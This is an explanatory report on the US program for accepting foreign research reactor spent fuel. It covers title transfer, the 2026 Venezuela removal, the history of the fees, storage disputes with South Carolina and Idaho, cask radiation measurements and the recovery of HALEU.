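On 22 July 1996, ten weeks after the original decision, the Department of Energy's *Revision to the Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996) allowed DOE to take title early to fuel from countries that were not high-income. Title could pass as soon as the loaded cask left the reactor site. DOE would choose the place of transfer case by case and write it into the operator's contract. Casks from Chile and Colombia arrived with the program's first shipment two months later.

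DOE kept the old rule for high-income countries because their operators could insure the voyage themselves, but by 2008 some no longer could. According to DOE's *Revised Record of Decision for the Environmental Impact Statement* (2008), insurance pools had begun to demand extra coverage, at an estimated cost of about $50,000 for each operator in a shipment. The smaller reactors often belonged to universities and research institutes that could not afford this, and one operator had refused to join a shipment without reimbursement. A fairly small extra cost was therefore enough to keep fuel abroad, even in a rich country.

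In August 2008 DOE extended early transfer of title to countries of any income level. Because early transfer moves the risk of a foreign accident onto the US government, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) must approve each case and may not delegate the decision. NNSA adopted a procedure and criteria for these decisions in February 2009, and its *Taking Title to U.S.-Origin Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2017) replaced them.

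### Venezuela's RV-1 reactor

In spring 2026, the United States removed the last HEU from RV-1, a research reactor near Caracas that ran on American and British fuel until it shut down in 1991. According to the Department of Energy's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026), the site still held 20 assemblies of British fuel, two American fuel plates and six coupons (small sample pieces).

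American teams had already taken fuel from the same reactor in the 1990s. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela*, which draws on a list that the American removal program released in 2015, records the removal of 54 assemblies in October 1998 and two more in November 1999, all containing American material. DOE's account, however, dates most of the removal to 1999. The British assemblies stayed behind because the program could then take only uranium enriched in the United States.

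The 2026 removal of fuel from Venezuela followed the usual steps, but faster than normal. The US energy secretary visited Venezuela in February. The Aviationist's *Highly Enriched Uranium Removed from Venezuela by Joint U.S., UK, and IAEA* (2026) reports that Venezuela asked the IAEA for help in removing the fuel, and the United States then agreed to take it. In March a team from the contractor that runs Savannah River checked what equipment was available at the Venezuelan site and whether everything would fit. At Savannah River, in South Carolina, staff had to resume maintenance, retrain operators and prepare equipment to receive the cask.

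The extraction took place from 18 to 29 April, according to MercoPress (2026). American and Venezuelan specialists packed fuel containing 13.5 kilograms of uranium into a cask supplied by the United States. Savannah River staff made sure the radiation surveys were complete and checked the documents against their site's requirements. The Venezuelan military then escorted the cask about 160 kilometers to Puerto Cabello, and the IAEA kept the material under safeguards throughout, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*.

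A British ship built for nuclear cargo, almost certainly the *Pacific Egret*, delivered the cask to Charleston in early May. After another radiation survey, the cask went overland to Savannah River, where DOE plans to turn the HEU into fuel for new reactor designs. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Removes Highly Enriched Uranium from Venezuela* (2026) reports that the fuel was removed less than six weeks after the first site visit.

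Liability was again a problem thirty years after the first South American shipment. The British government accepted a liability of up to £10 billion for any risk not covered by commercial insurance or the Price-Anderson Act, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2026), the record of the British Parliament. The government thought a claim very unlikely. NNSA had the power to take title to the fuel in Venezuela, which would bring the voyage under the Act. Even if it did, the Act and commercial insurance together did not cover the whole risk.

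#### The authority for accepting the fuel

NNSA did not say which decision allowed it to accept the fuel. The American plates and coupons fit the 1996 rules, because Venezuela was on the list of countries and the reactor had shut down. The British assemblies did not fit those rules, so the most likely authority for them is the 2009 decision on gap material, which allows the program to take HEU from another supplier. The general offer had expired in 2019, so NNSA presumably also relied on the extension to May 2029, which allows exemptions. The Department of Energy's *EIS-0218-SA-08* (2019) is the environmental review for that extension.

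The British fuel met the 2009 conditions only on a generous reading. The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives its enrichment as just above 20 percent, barely enough to count as HEU. At that level, 13.5 kilograms of uranium contains about 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 12.6 kilograms in the same weight of the 93 percent material that the United States used to export. It would be hard to make even a crude nuclear device from so little. It is easier to accept that the fuel had no other reasonable route to safety, since Britain's Dounreay plant had given up reprocessing in 2001 and the British government offered a ship but nowhere to put the fuel.

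#### Why it took until 2026

The program did not cover the British fuel before January 2009. After that, removing it still required the cooperation of a Venezuelan government that was on bad terms with the United States, and the American embassy in Caracas closed in 2019. In January 2026, the Trump administration ousted and arrested President Nicolás Maduro. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) notes that the fuel was removed four months later. The embassy had reopened in February, and Venezuela's "de facto authorities", as the British minister called them, had requested help.

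The head of NNSA said that the teams had completed in months what would normally have taken years, so the practical work was evidently not what had kept the fuel in Venezuela for so long. Other operators could not count on the same speed, because this shipment was small, the fuel had been decaying for 35 years, and the American and British governments both gave the operation priority. Venezuela's consent came from authorities who had taken over after the United States removed the president.

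## What does it cost to send fuel back, and who pays?

A reactor operator in a high-income country pays DOE a fee for taking its spent fuel, and also pays to prepare the fuel and ship it to South Carolina or Idaho. For operators in other countries, the United States pays for everything. In 1996 DOE classified 17 of the 41 eligible countries as high-income.

### Why some countries pay and others do not

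The Department of Energy (DOE) considered charging every operator the full cost of taking the fuel, charging nobody, and charging the full cost only in high-income countries. According to its Record of Decision, many operators outside the high-income countries, perhaps all of them, could not have afforded the full cost, and neither could some operators in high-income countries. If DOE had charged them anyway, their fuel would have stayed where it was, and someone might have diverted the highly enriched uranium to a weapons program. If DOE had charged nobody, American taxpayers would have paid for operators who could afford the cost themselves.

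DOE decided to charge operators in high-income countries what it called a competitive fee. It wanted to recover as much of its cost from them as it could without pushing any of them towards reprocessing. The price of reprocessing therefore limited the fee, whatever DOE's own costs were. If returning the fuel cost more, an operator with HEU could send it to a reprocessing plant instead.

DOE uses the World Bank's classification of national economies to decide who pays. The classification is simple to apply, but it measures the country's income, not the reactor operator's. GAO's 2004 audit mentions an Austrian university that wanted to return its HEU but had no money for transport. DOE hoped to lower the university's costs by adding its fuel to a shipment from Greece or Turkey, both of which were in the free group in 1996.

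A country can also move from one class to another while the program is running, and the Department of Energy (1999) issued a clarification of how such a change would affect the fee. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Revised Fee Policy for Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2012) describes it as the only revision of the fee policy up to that time. DOE officials told GAO in 2004 that Greece, Portugal and South Korea had become high-income countries since 1996. All three had returned fuel by then, but GAO's table shows no fees from any of them. Either they had shipped before their status changed, or DOE had let them keep their original terms.

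### The 1996 fee

The Department of Energy's *Establishment of the Fee Policy for Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1996) set a maximum fee of $4,500 per kilogram for aluminum-based HEU fuel and all TRIGA fuel, and $3,750 per kilogram for aluminum-based LEU fuel. DOE wrote the actual fee into each operator's contract and collected it when it accepted the fuel at the storage site.

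DOE charges by total mass, which includes the cladding, the structural parts, the aluminum mixed with the uranium, and any can in which the operator has sealed a damaged element. GAO's 1994 estimate of the eligible fuel works out to about 5 kilograms per element, of which only roughly 850 grams would be uranium. At the HEU rate, the fee for a 5-kilogram element would have been $22,500.

Because the fee is based on total mass, an operator pays more per kilogram of uranium when its fuel elements contain little uranium, as HEU elements do. By 2004 Canadian operators had paid $1.6 million to return 11 kilograms of uranium, all of it HEU, or about $145,000 per kilogram. Danish operators had paid $5.7 million to return 315 kilograms, nearly all LEU, or about $18,000 per kilogram. Total mass is probably still the fairer basis for the fee, since the work of handling and storing fuel depends more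 on the number and size of the elements than on the uranium inside them.

The fee covered everything DOE would do with the fuel after receiving it, including burying it in a repository. It did not cover inspecting the fuel, preparing the documents, canning damaged elements or transporting the casks. Operators in high-income countries paid for these separately, including the extra cost of chartering ships to reach the military ports.

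Operators faced much higher charges under the 1996 notice than under the earlier Off-Site Fuels Policy. The old charge for ordinary HEU fuel was $1,000 per kilogram, less the value of the recovered uranium. The 1996 notice gave no credit for that uranium.

According to GAO's 2004 audit, DOE never intended the 1996 fees to cover the full cost of managing the fuel or the long-term cost of disposal. Yet both rates were above the $3,500 per kilogram that DOE had estimated for all the work, including disposal, in a preliminary analysis in 1994. DOE must have raised its estimate in between, or concluded that the earlier figure left too much out.

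#### The comparison with reprocessing

DOE set its fees to be competitive with the estimated cost of reprocessing, but GAO did not report the estimate. At equal prices, DOE's offer was better for most operators because DOE kept the radioactive waste, while the European reprocessing plants returned it. This mattered less in Belgium, which planned to put its waste in an underground repository. In 2004, a Belgian operator was sending spent HEU fuel to a French plant, which diluted the uranium to LEU and returned the waste.

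Operators could send HEU fuel to a foreign reprocessing plant instead, which limited what DOE could charge to take it. No foreign plant could reprocess the new LEU fuels in 1996, so there was little limit on what DOE could charge for those. A commercial supplier in DOE's position would probably have charged more for LEU than for HEU, but DOE charged less to avoid penalizing operators who had converted their reactors. For TRIGA fuel, however, DOE charged the same whether it contained HEU or LEU.

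### How much of the cost did the fees recover?

From fiscal year 1996 to fiscal year 2004, DOE received $97.3 million in fees and spent $116.1 million on the program, both in 2004 dollars. The fees covered 84 percent of the spending. Three countries paid nearly three-quarters of the fees.

| Country | Fees paid, fiscal years 1996–2004 (millions of 2004 dollars) |
|---|---:|
| Japan | 36.9 |
| Germany | 21.9 |
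| Sweden | 12.4 |
| Denmark | 5.7 |
| Italy | 5.3 |
| Switzerland | 3.4 |
| Netherlands | 2.6 |
| Australia | 2.2 |
| Canada | 1.6 |
| Taiwan | 1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 |
| Austria | 1.3 |
| Spain | 0.9 |
| Total | 97.3 |

The spending included the transport of fuel from countries in the free group. GAO did not say how much this transport cost, so the paying operators may have covered all of DOE's immediate costs for their own fuel and some of the costs for everyone else's. GAO wrote that DOE paid "most" of the free group's transport costs, although DOE had promised in the 1996 notice to pay all of them, so some operators in that group may have paid minor expenses themselves.

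The 84 percent figure makes the program look cheaper than it was. DOE counted only part of the cost of running the storage facilities, and left out long-term storage, transport to a repository and permanent disposal. To cover what the 1996 notice described, the fees had to pay for these too, and most of the bills would reach DOE long after the operators had paid. The shortfall is therefore at least $18.8 million.

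### GAO's advice and the 2012 increase

By 2004 DOE was planning to extend the program by five or ten years, which would bring in mostly LEU from converted reactors. GAO pointed out that keeping the 1996 fees through a ten-year extension would leave them unchanged for 23 years. It recommended that DOE consider incentives for returning HEU, including lower fees, and evaluate higher fees for LEU. GAO said DOE should raise the LEU fees only if this would not harm conversion or the return of HEU, or place an unmanageable burden on the reactors.

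DOE agreed with both recommendations but acted on only one. GAO later reported that DOE had begun to offer incentives for HEU case by case. GAO followed up several times on LEU fees, found that DOE had taken no action and planned none, and closed the recommendation as not implemented.

In January 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration announced that it would raise the fees, explaining that the cost of managing spent fuel had risen dramatically since 1996. It phased in the increases in three steps to give the paying countries time to find the money. The table shows the maximum 1996 rates and the rates that replaced them, in dollars per kilogram of total mass.

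| From | Aluminum-based LEU | TRIGA LEU | HEU of either type |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 1996 | 3,750 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 31 January 2012 | 5,625 | 5,625 | 4,500 |
| 1 January 2014 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 6,750 |
| 1 January 2016 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 9,000 |

NNSA described this as a 100 percent increase, which is correct except for TRIGA LEU, whose rate rose by two-thirds. US consumer prices rose by about half between 1996 and 2016, so a doubled fee was a little under a third higher in real terms. DOE had published the fee separately from the Record of Decision partly so that it could adjust for inflation, but then made no adjustment for almost sixteen years.

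From January 2012 until the end of 2015, it cost more to return a kilogram of LEU fuel than a kilogram of HEU fuel. The difference was $1,125 in the first two years and $750 in the next two. This was close to what GAO had recommended in 2004, although NNSA did not mention the advice or explain why the LEU fee went up first. The schedule gave owners of HEU a reason to ship it before the price rose. It also meant that operators who had converted to LEU paid more per kilogram than those who had not, which DOE had set out to avoid in 1996. In 2016 the HEU fee doubled, the opposite of what GAO had suggested, and HEU again became the more expensive fuel to return.

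For an operator with 500 kilograms of spent fuel, or about 100 elements of average weight, the fees before shipping would be as follows.

| 500 kg of total mass | At the 1996 maximum | At the 2016 rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aluminum-based HEU | $2,250,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Aluminum-based LEU | $1,875,000 | $3,750,000 |
| TRIGA HEU | $2,250,000 | $4,500,000 |
| TRIGA LEU | $2,250,000 | $3,750,000 |

#### The minimum fee

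NNSA also introduced a minimum fee of $200,000 per shipment, which took effect immediately. At the 2016 rates, the minimum applies to any shipment lighter than about 22 kilograms of HEU fuel or 27 kilograms of LEU fuel, which is roughly five average elements. An operator shipping two HEU elements that together weigh 10 kilograms would owe $90,000 by weight but has to pay $200,000. In 1996 the same shipment would have cost at most $45,000 by weight.

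The minimum affects small reactors most. For the operator with two elements, it added about $155,000 to the 1996 price, three times the insurance cost that had led one operator to refuse to join a shipment a few years earlier. NNSA's reason was that accepting even a small shipment takes a certain amount of work. But a small institution may find even a few elements of HEU hard to guard, so the United States might have wanted to make them cheap to return.

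#### How firm was the price?

The 1996 notice let DOE raise or lower the fee at any time, but only for fuel not already under contract. In 2012 NNSA announced that it would also negotiate an "equitable adjustment" with operators who had already signed contracts. It reserved the right to depart from the standard fee in an individual contract in unique and compelling circumstances.

Even so, operators knew the price in advance and could budget for it. The sister program that returns Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia had no set price for spent fuel, because Russia declined to agree on a fixed fee in case its costs rose. Russia estimated that transporting and disposing of the first spent fuel shipment, from Uzbekistan, would cost $5.7 million. The United States was paying, so DOE, not the reactor operators, bore the uncertainty. An operator that had to ask its own government or university for the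 money would have found such terms much harder to accept.

### When is it worth returning the fuel?

An owner deciding whether to return an item has to compare two outcomes. If it keeps the item, it gains the value of any further use, U, but at some point has to pay D, the cost of the cheapest other way of disposing of it. Keeping the item is therefore worth U − D. If the owner returns it, it receives a payment p and spends s on preparing and sending it, so returning the item is worth p − s. Where the owner pays a fee, p is negative. The owner returns the item if

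p − s ≥ U − D.

This condition is equivalent to p ≥ U − D + s. The right-hand side is the owner's reservation price, the lowest payment for which they would return the item. If this price is negative, the owner would pay to get rid of the item.

Spent fuel usually has a negative reservation price, because the reactor can no longer use it and it is expensive to dispose of. Suppose that an operator in a high-income country has 500 kilograms of spent HEU fuel, that other disposal would cost $4 million, and that preparation and shipping would cost $1 million. U is zero, so the reservation price is 0 − 4 + 1, or minus $3 million. The operator would accept the 1996 fee of $2.25 million but refuse the 2016 fee of $4.5 million, unless the cost of other disposal had risen to at least $5.5 million.

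In the free group, p and s are zero, so the condition becomes D ≥ U. An operator whose fuel has no further use should return it if every other form of disposal would cost something. In practice, s is never quite zero, because the operator has to spend staff time on the shipment and may face local opposition.

U is much higher for HEU that a reactor is still using. An operator who gives it up must either close the reactor or pay for LEU fuel and, usually, for conversion. U includes the money the operator saves by avoiding these outcomes and the better performance it gets from HEU. Even if the United States takes the fuel free of charge, the operator may still be better off keeping it.

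Fresh fuel affects the calculation similarly. By 2004 South Korea had returned the spent HEU fuel from a closed reactor but had not agreed to return its fresh HEU, although the program treated both alike. GAO gave no reason, but a likely one is that fresh fuel still has some value to its owner and is much easier to store than spent fuel, which makes U higher and D lower.

The cost of disposing of the fuel another way also depends on the owner's circumstances. It is very high for an operator whose storage pool is full, but falls once a country has built its own store. The Netherlands completed one in 2003 that can hold spent fuel from its research and power reactors for 100 years. Because the Dutch have already paid for the building, they would save little by sending the next batch of research reactor fuel to the United States.

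### Was the fee too high for HEU or too low for LEU?

A lower HEU fee could bring in more fuel only from owners who would return it at the lower price but not at the existing one. There seem to have been few such owners in 2004. GAO listed eleven countries that had no plans to return all their American HEU, and eight of them had been in the group that was exempt from the fee in 1996. Of the other three, GAO mentioned the cost of returning the fuel as a possible obstacle only for Austria, and the example it gave was transport, which a lower fee would not have paid for.

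Operators in paying countries had also sent back about 826 kilograms of HEU, or 90 percent of the 914 kilograms that DOE had recovered by then. These returns show that many operators preferred paying the fee to their other options, but they don't prove that the fee was harmless, since most of the eligible HEU was in those countries to begin with.

The fee may have mattered more in Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which were arranging their own disposal for some or all of their remaining HEU. DOE officials told GAO they supported these arrangements. If the HEU ended up diluted or in secure storage, the United States had little reason to lower its fee to get it back. GAO's suggestion of a lower HEU fee was reasonable, but it would probably have recovered little extra material from countries where the HEU was a concern.

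The case that the LEU fee was too low is stronger. In 2003 operators in several countries asked DOE to keep the program open beyond its original end date. Those in Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden wanted to be sure they could dispose of their LEU fuel. One of the LEU fuels developed by the conversion program was difficult to reprocess, and operators had no alternative to the American offer unless their country had its own store, as the Netherlands did. For these operators D was high, and most could presumably have paid more than $3,750 per kilogram. If a higher fee had led a few of them to drop out, the only fuel the United States would have failed to recover was LEU.

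The argument against a higher LEU fee is that it discourages conversion, because an operator still using HEU will count the future cost of disposing of LEU fuel as part of the cost of converting. A higher fee may therefore keep in use the HEU that DOE wants back. It would also have been unfair to the many operators who had converted at their own expense on the understanding that the United States would take their fuel. Raising the price once they had no other outlet would have exploited their cooperation. GAO's condition that an increase must not harm conversion addressed the first objection, but it gave operators who had already converted little protection beyond the limit on unmanageable burdens.

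Neither fee could do much to recover HEU that its owners still wanted to use, because they would have given it up only if DOE paid them. A State Department official suggested to GAO that DOE could buy LEU fuel to replace the HEU, or offer research grants to an operator who agreed to close the reactor. Offering such payments case by case costs less than cutting the fee for everyone, since most operators would have returned their fuel anyway. But other operators may hear of the payments and delay their own shipments to try to get one.

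## Where does the returned fuel end up, and who at home had to agree?

Most of the fuel returned under the Acceptance Program goes to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A much smaller amount went to Idaho, which has received no foreign research reactor fuel since 2012. In 1996 DOE planned to store the fuel at both sites for a limited time and then bury it in a permanent repository. The United States still has no such repository, so the program has moved a storage problem from reactor sites abroad to two American states. DOE has had to bargain with those states and with the towns near the ports.

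### The 1996 plan

The Department of Energy had considered five of its sites for the foreign fuel. It ruled out Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and the Nevada Test Site in June 1995, when it decided where to keep all the spent fuel it managed, including its own. The decision assigned fuel to sites by type, and the department applied it to the foreign fuel in 1996.

The TRIGA fuel bound for Idaho was easier to manage than the aluminum-based fuel. It is robust, Idaho already had dry storage for it, and DOE expected to do little further work before burying it.

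DOE wanted to find a treatment method by 2000 that would make the aluminum-based fuel suitable for a repository, preferably without separating the uranium from the rest. In the meantime, Savannah River would store the fuel under water and monitor it. DOE knew of no technical reason why this would be unsafe, but it committed not to store the fuel indefinitely in a form it could not bury.

If no new method was ready by 2000, DOE could use the F-Canyon, a plant at Savannah River that dissolves nuclear material and separates it chemically. DOE was already running the plant to stabilize other materials and expected it to be available for foreign fuel until about 2002. The F-Canyon could handle only LEU, so workers would dilute any HEU with depleted uranium near the start of the process, and the plant would never produce separated HEU. This avoided DOE's main objection to reprocessing in Europe.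 DOE still promised an independent study of the cost and the proliferation risks before using the plant.

One commenter argued that chemical separation was the only proven way to prepare the fuel for disposal, and asked DOE to delay the whole decision until engineers had finished checking whether the separation plants could survive a severe earthquake. DOE declined, and began taking the fuel before it knew how it would dispose of it. Its reasons for not waiting were that further delay might lead reactor operators to abandon conversion, and that its impact statement had already covered storage for up to 40 years.

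### What became of the plan

In 2000 DOE chose a method called melt and dilute, which would have melted the fuel with depleted uranium and cast the mixture into LEU ingots for burial. DOE never built the plant needed to do this. The F-Canyon has since closed, and DOE now describes the H-Canyon, a similar plant at Savannah River, as the only one of its kind still operating at production scale in the United States. In 2013 DOE decided to process part of the stored fuel there.

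Much of the rest stayed in storage pools. Newly arrived fuel would go into L-Basin, a pool at Savannah River, or stay in its casks, according to NNSA's *Supplement Analysis for the Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program* (2019), the environmental review for the program's extension to 2029. DOE had hoped to have a treatment method in use by 2000, but in 2019 it was still evaluating what to do with the fuel after storage.

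The repository has not been built either. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987, and the Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010. Exchange Monitor's *Idaho, DOE announce ‘targeted waiver’ of settlement agreement* calls the repository canceled. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026), an audit mainly of a DOE test reactor in Idaho, describes progress toward any permanent repository as stalled.

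DOE pays for this delay because the fee already covered burial, so it cannot bill the foreign operators for the extra years of storage. Those operators still got what the program promised them, even though the American half of the plan did not go as intended.

### South Carolina and the ports

South Carolina was to receive most of the fuel, so it had the most to lose if the repository never opened. The state sued over the urgent-relief shipments of 1994, arguing that DOE should have finished a full environmental impact statement first. It lost on appeal in 1995.

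South Carolina's governor was among about 35 people and officials who wrote to the Department of Energy (DOE) about the final impact statement in 1996. In response, DOE invited the state to take part in the study of chemical separation and promised to issue a second Record of Decision by about the end of 1999. DOE said this second decision would assure the host states that it was giving the new treatment method enough priority. The 1996 decision set no penalty for missing the 1999 date.

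The other center of opposition was Concord, California, where DOE expected only five shipments in 13 years. Senator Dianne Feinstein, two members of Congress and local mayors wrote to DOE. Some commenters pointed out that the port was close to the densely populated San Francisco Bay area and exposed to earthquakes. Others complained that DOE had not said which local streets the fuel would use. DOE replied that streets and railways might change before a shipment, so it would choose the route nearer the time.

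Many people around Concord also objected that local governments would have to pay for police, crowd control and emergency crews. DOE offered to reimburse local agencies for the extra cost, or to supply the money or equipment they needed. The offer was reasonable, since the towns gained nothing in particular from the shipments and the amounts were probably small compared with the cost of chartering a ship. It did not address the objection to having the fuel there at all.

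By 2019 NNSA was planning to bring all fuel from overseas through Charleston. Any TRIGA fuel bound for Idaho would then have to cross most of the country by truck. NNSA did not explain this choice, but with so little TRIGA fuel arriving, a second port may not have been worth the trouble. The longer drive exposes more people to a little radiation. NNSA estimated that, with every cask at the legal radiation limit, the public along the route would receive about 14 times as much radiation from a truck to Idaho as from one to Savannah River, although both doses were far too low to be expected to cause a single death.

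### The Idaho settlement

Idaho had negotiated limits on foreign fuel shipments before the program started. According to World Nuclear News' *Agreement waiver to enable INL to receive used fuel*, the state had sued to limit shipments of spent fuel to DOE's site there, and it settled with DOE and the US Navy in 1995. The settlement allowed DOE to bring in up to 61 shipments of foreign TRIGA fuel before the end of 2000. Before DOE accepted any, it had to notify the governor, and the Secretary of Energy had to certify that the shipments were necessary for national security and nonproliferation.

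The limit of 61 was far more than DOE needed. DOE had forecast 163 casks of TRIGA fuel for the whole program, but NNSA counts only 28 received or expected up to 2029. Even if every cask had traveled separately, DOE would not have reached the limit.

A different part of the settlement stopped the shipments. DOE missed one of the agreed milestones in 2012, and the settlement bars it from bringing such fuel into Idaho until it meets the milestone or the state waives it. NNSA will not bring TRIGA fuel to the United States unless Idaho can receive it. Foreign operators of TRIGA reactors therefore lost the ability to return their fuel because of a dispute between DOE and Idaho that did not involve them.

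Idaho has since made exceptions, but not for foreign fuel. A supplementary agreement in 2019 let the laboratory receive small amounts of commercial fuel for research once DOE had made progress on treating the site's liquid waste, and 25 fuel rods arrived in 2023, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Research Quantities of Commercial Nuclear Fuel*. In April 2025 the state signed a further waiver. It covers one cask of fuel from a commercial power plant and small amounts from American university reactors, some of which might otherwise have had to shut down, according to the State of Idaho's *Idaho and Trump Administration sign agreement to support U.S. nuclear energy future* (2025). The announcement does not mention foreign fuel.

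The first university fuel is to come from Penn State. DOE Office of Environmental Management's *Idaho to Receive Used Fuel, Supporting Nuclear Energy and Medical Research* (2026) reports that workers in Idaho had made and tested four steel canisters for it by April 2026. Like foreign operators in 1993, American universities had full storage and nowhere to send their fuel, and Idaho chose to help the universities.

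Even if Idaho agreed to accept foreign fuel again, there might be little room for it. The building that stores fuel from research and test reactors will fill up between 2028 and 2030 if DOE does nothing, according to GAO. In February 2025, DOE's Idaho office proposed rearranging the building for about $4 million, which would create enough space until 2036. GAO found that senior managers had still not finished evaluating the plan, which DOE agreed to do. Most of the demand for space comes from the Advanced Test Reactor, which the Navy uses to test materials for its submarines and aircraft carriers, and foreign fuel would add to that demand.

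The settlement also requires DOE to remove all spent fuel from Idaho by 1 January 2035. For each day it is late, DOE must pay the state $60,000, or about $22 million a year, if Congress provides the money. Yet under the Idaho office's draft plan, fuel from the test reactor could keep going into the building until about 2085. Without a repository or another state willing to take the fuel, DOE will probably have to renegotiate the deadline or start paying.

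Idaho's written settlement gave it far more control than South Carolina got from DOE's promises. Shipments to Idaho stopped when DOE missed a milestone there, but fuel kept arriving at Savannah River in South Carolina after DOE missed its target for a treatment method.

DOE is now asking states to volunteer to host what it calls Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses. On 2 December 2026, local television reported that DOE had picked three states. Mullenix (2026) reports in *Idaho continues negotiations for nuclear lifecycle innovation campus as three other states* that Idaho was not among them but was still negotiating. Idaho's governor had already made protecting the region's groundwater a non-negotiable condition, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *In nuclear campus talks, Idaho Gov. Brad Little says protecting Snake aquifer* (2026).

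### How much radiation do the casks give off?

Many of the objections were about safety, and NNSA now has more than 20 years of measurements to compare with the forecasts. The legal limit for a cask in transit is 10 millirem per hour at 2 meters. For comparison, the average person in the United States receives about 311 millirem a year from natural sources. In 1996 DOE calculated the effects of the shipments twice, once with every cask at the legal limit and once at a tenth of it, which was closer to its past experience.

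The lower assumption proved to be the better one, as NNSA's figures show.

| Period | Finding | Compared with the limit or the 1996 assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to April 2004 | Doses calculated from cask measurements | About 40 times lower than assumed |
| August 2004 to September 2008 | Average of 4.1 millirem per hour at the surface | About 17 times lower than assumed |
| 2004 to July 2017 | Average of about 1 millirem per hour at 2 meters | About a tenth of the legal limit |

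A worker standing 2 meters from an average cask would take 100 hours to receive 100 millirem, the annual dose at which DOE requires contractors to replace a worker. If the cask's radiation were at the legal limit, it would take 10 hours. Records from two recent shipments suggest that unloading a cask takes about 25 minutes, less than the hour DOE had assumed. But eight to eleven inspectors attended, more than the five DOE had allowed for, so more people received a small dose.

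Between 2004 and 2008, the highest reading at the surface of any cask was 65.5 millirem per hour, more than six times the average peak. This did not breach the limit described above, which applies at 2 meters.

These measurements ease the worry about normal shipments but provide little evidence about a serious accident or an attack, which was the more natural fear for people living near Concord or Charleston. None of the accidents that DOE analyzed in 1996 has happened. But NNSA estimated, using the population expected in 2030, that if an explosion pierced a cask at Charleston, the radiation released could eventually cause about 22 fatal cancers, in addition to any deaths from the blast. The area has grown faster than DOE forecast, with about 773,000 people living within 50 miles of the port in 2010 instead of the predicted 592,000. Since the harm depends on how many people live nearby, it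 was reasonable for the Bay Area to raise its population as an objection, even though such an event is very unlikely.

### From waste to reactor fuel

In 1996, DOE preferred to bury the uranium along with the rest of the spent fuel. By 2026 it wanted to recover some of it, because companies developing new reactors need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Existing power reactors use less enriched fuel, so few suppliers make HALEU.

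GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) found that only Russia and China can produce high-assay low-enriched uranium at large scale. The European company Urenco expects to make 10 metric tons a year in Britain, but not until the early 2030s. DOE expected to have about 21.2 metric tons available for American developers by the end of 2028, and its officials said demand would probably exceed this. More than a dozen developers had asked for some. GAO also warned that long-term forecasts vary widely because nobody knows how many of the new reactor designs will be built.

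The government decides who gets the material in the meantime. In July 2026 it promised some to NASA for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and some to Radiant Industries for a small reactor for the Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

HEU is useful here because it can be diluted into a larger quantity of HALEU. Suppose that DOE recovers 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 80 percent, a typical level for spent HEU fuel, and mixes it with x kilograms of natural uranium to reach 19.75 percent, just under the limit for LEU. The amount of uranium-235 must be the same before and after mixing, so

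0.80 + 0.007x = 0.1975(1 + x).

This gives x ≈ 3.2, so each kilogram of HEU yields about 4.2 kilograms of HALEU, before any losses in processing. The spent fuel removed from Venezuela in 2026 barely counted as HEU, so each kilogram of its uranium would yield little more than a kilogram of HALEU. The Department of Energy nevertheless plans to process it into HALEU at the H-Canyon. The fuel is currently in storage at Savannah River.

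Returned LEU fuel could become valuable too. Much of the fuel developed for converted reactors was enriched to just under 20 percent when new, which makes it HALEU, and some of it will still be above 5 percent after use. Whether this uranium is worth recovering depends on how the cost of chemical processing compares with the price of newly enriched uranium.

If recovery does pay, the present fee will be harder to justify. Giving owners no credit for their uranium was fair enough when DOE planned to bury it, but an operator who pays $9,000 per kilogram to return HEU fuel could now reasonably ask for a share of DOE's gains.

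### The Japanese shipment of May 2026

The largest recent return was already HALEU. On 7 May 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced the transfer of 1.7 metric tons from Japan's Fast Critical Assembly, a shut-down experimental reactor. NNSA's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) calls it the largest single international shipment of uranium in the agency's history. It equals about 8 percent of what DOE expected to have available for developers by the end of 2028.

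The material went to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which is to turn it into a form American companies can use. Nuclear News' *NNSA receives largest-ever HALEU shipment from Japan for use by U.S. industry* (2026) links the shipment to President Trump's order to set aside at least 20 metric tons of HALEU for private companies.

The shipment was probably not part of the Acceptance Program, although NNSA has not said so. The material went to neither of the program's two storage sites. NNSA's 2019 review treated fresh HEU sent to Y-12 as part of a separate return program. Its forecast of Japan's remaining shipments to the Acceptance Program covered up to 2,100 fuel elements from five other reactors and did not include this HALEU.

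The HALEU removal was probably a related operation under the two countries' long-standing cooperation, rather than part of the Acceptance Program. The same review did describe HEU and plutonium removed earlier from the Fast Critical Assembly, in an operation completed in 2016, as eligible for the program. But that did not cover the HALEU, and the exemptions available since 2019 are aimed mainly at HEU and plutonium.

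The distinction affects any count of the uranium the program receives. NNSA expected the program to have received about 7 metric tons by 2029, and including the Japanese HALEU would raise that figure by nearly a quarter.

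## How often was the deadline moved, and why?

DOE has moved the program's end date twice. In 2004 it gave all eligible operators another ten years. In 2019 it let the general offer expire, and since then the program has been open only to operators with an exemption from NNSA. These exemptions last until May 2029 at the latest.

| Date of decision or proposal | Fuel must leave the reactor by | Fuel must reach the United States by | Open to |
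|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | 12 May 2006 | 12 May 2009 | All eligible operators |
| December 2004 | 12 May 2016 | 12 May 2019 | All eligible operators, and Australia's replacement reactor |
| April 2019 | Set case by case | 12 May 2029 | Operators with an exemption |

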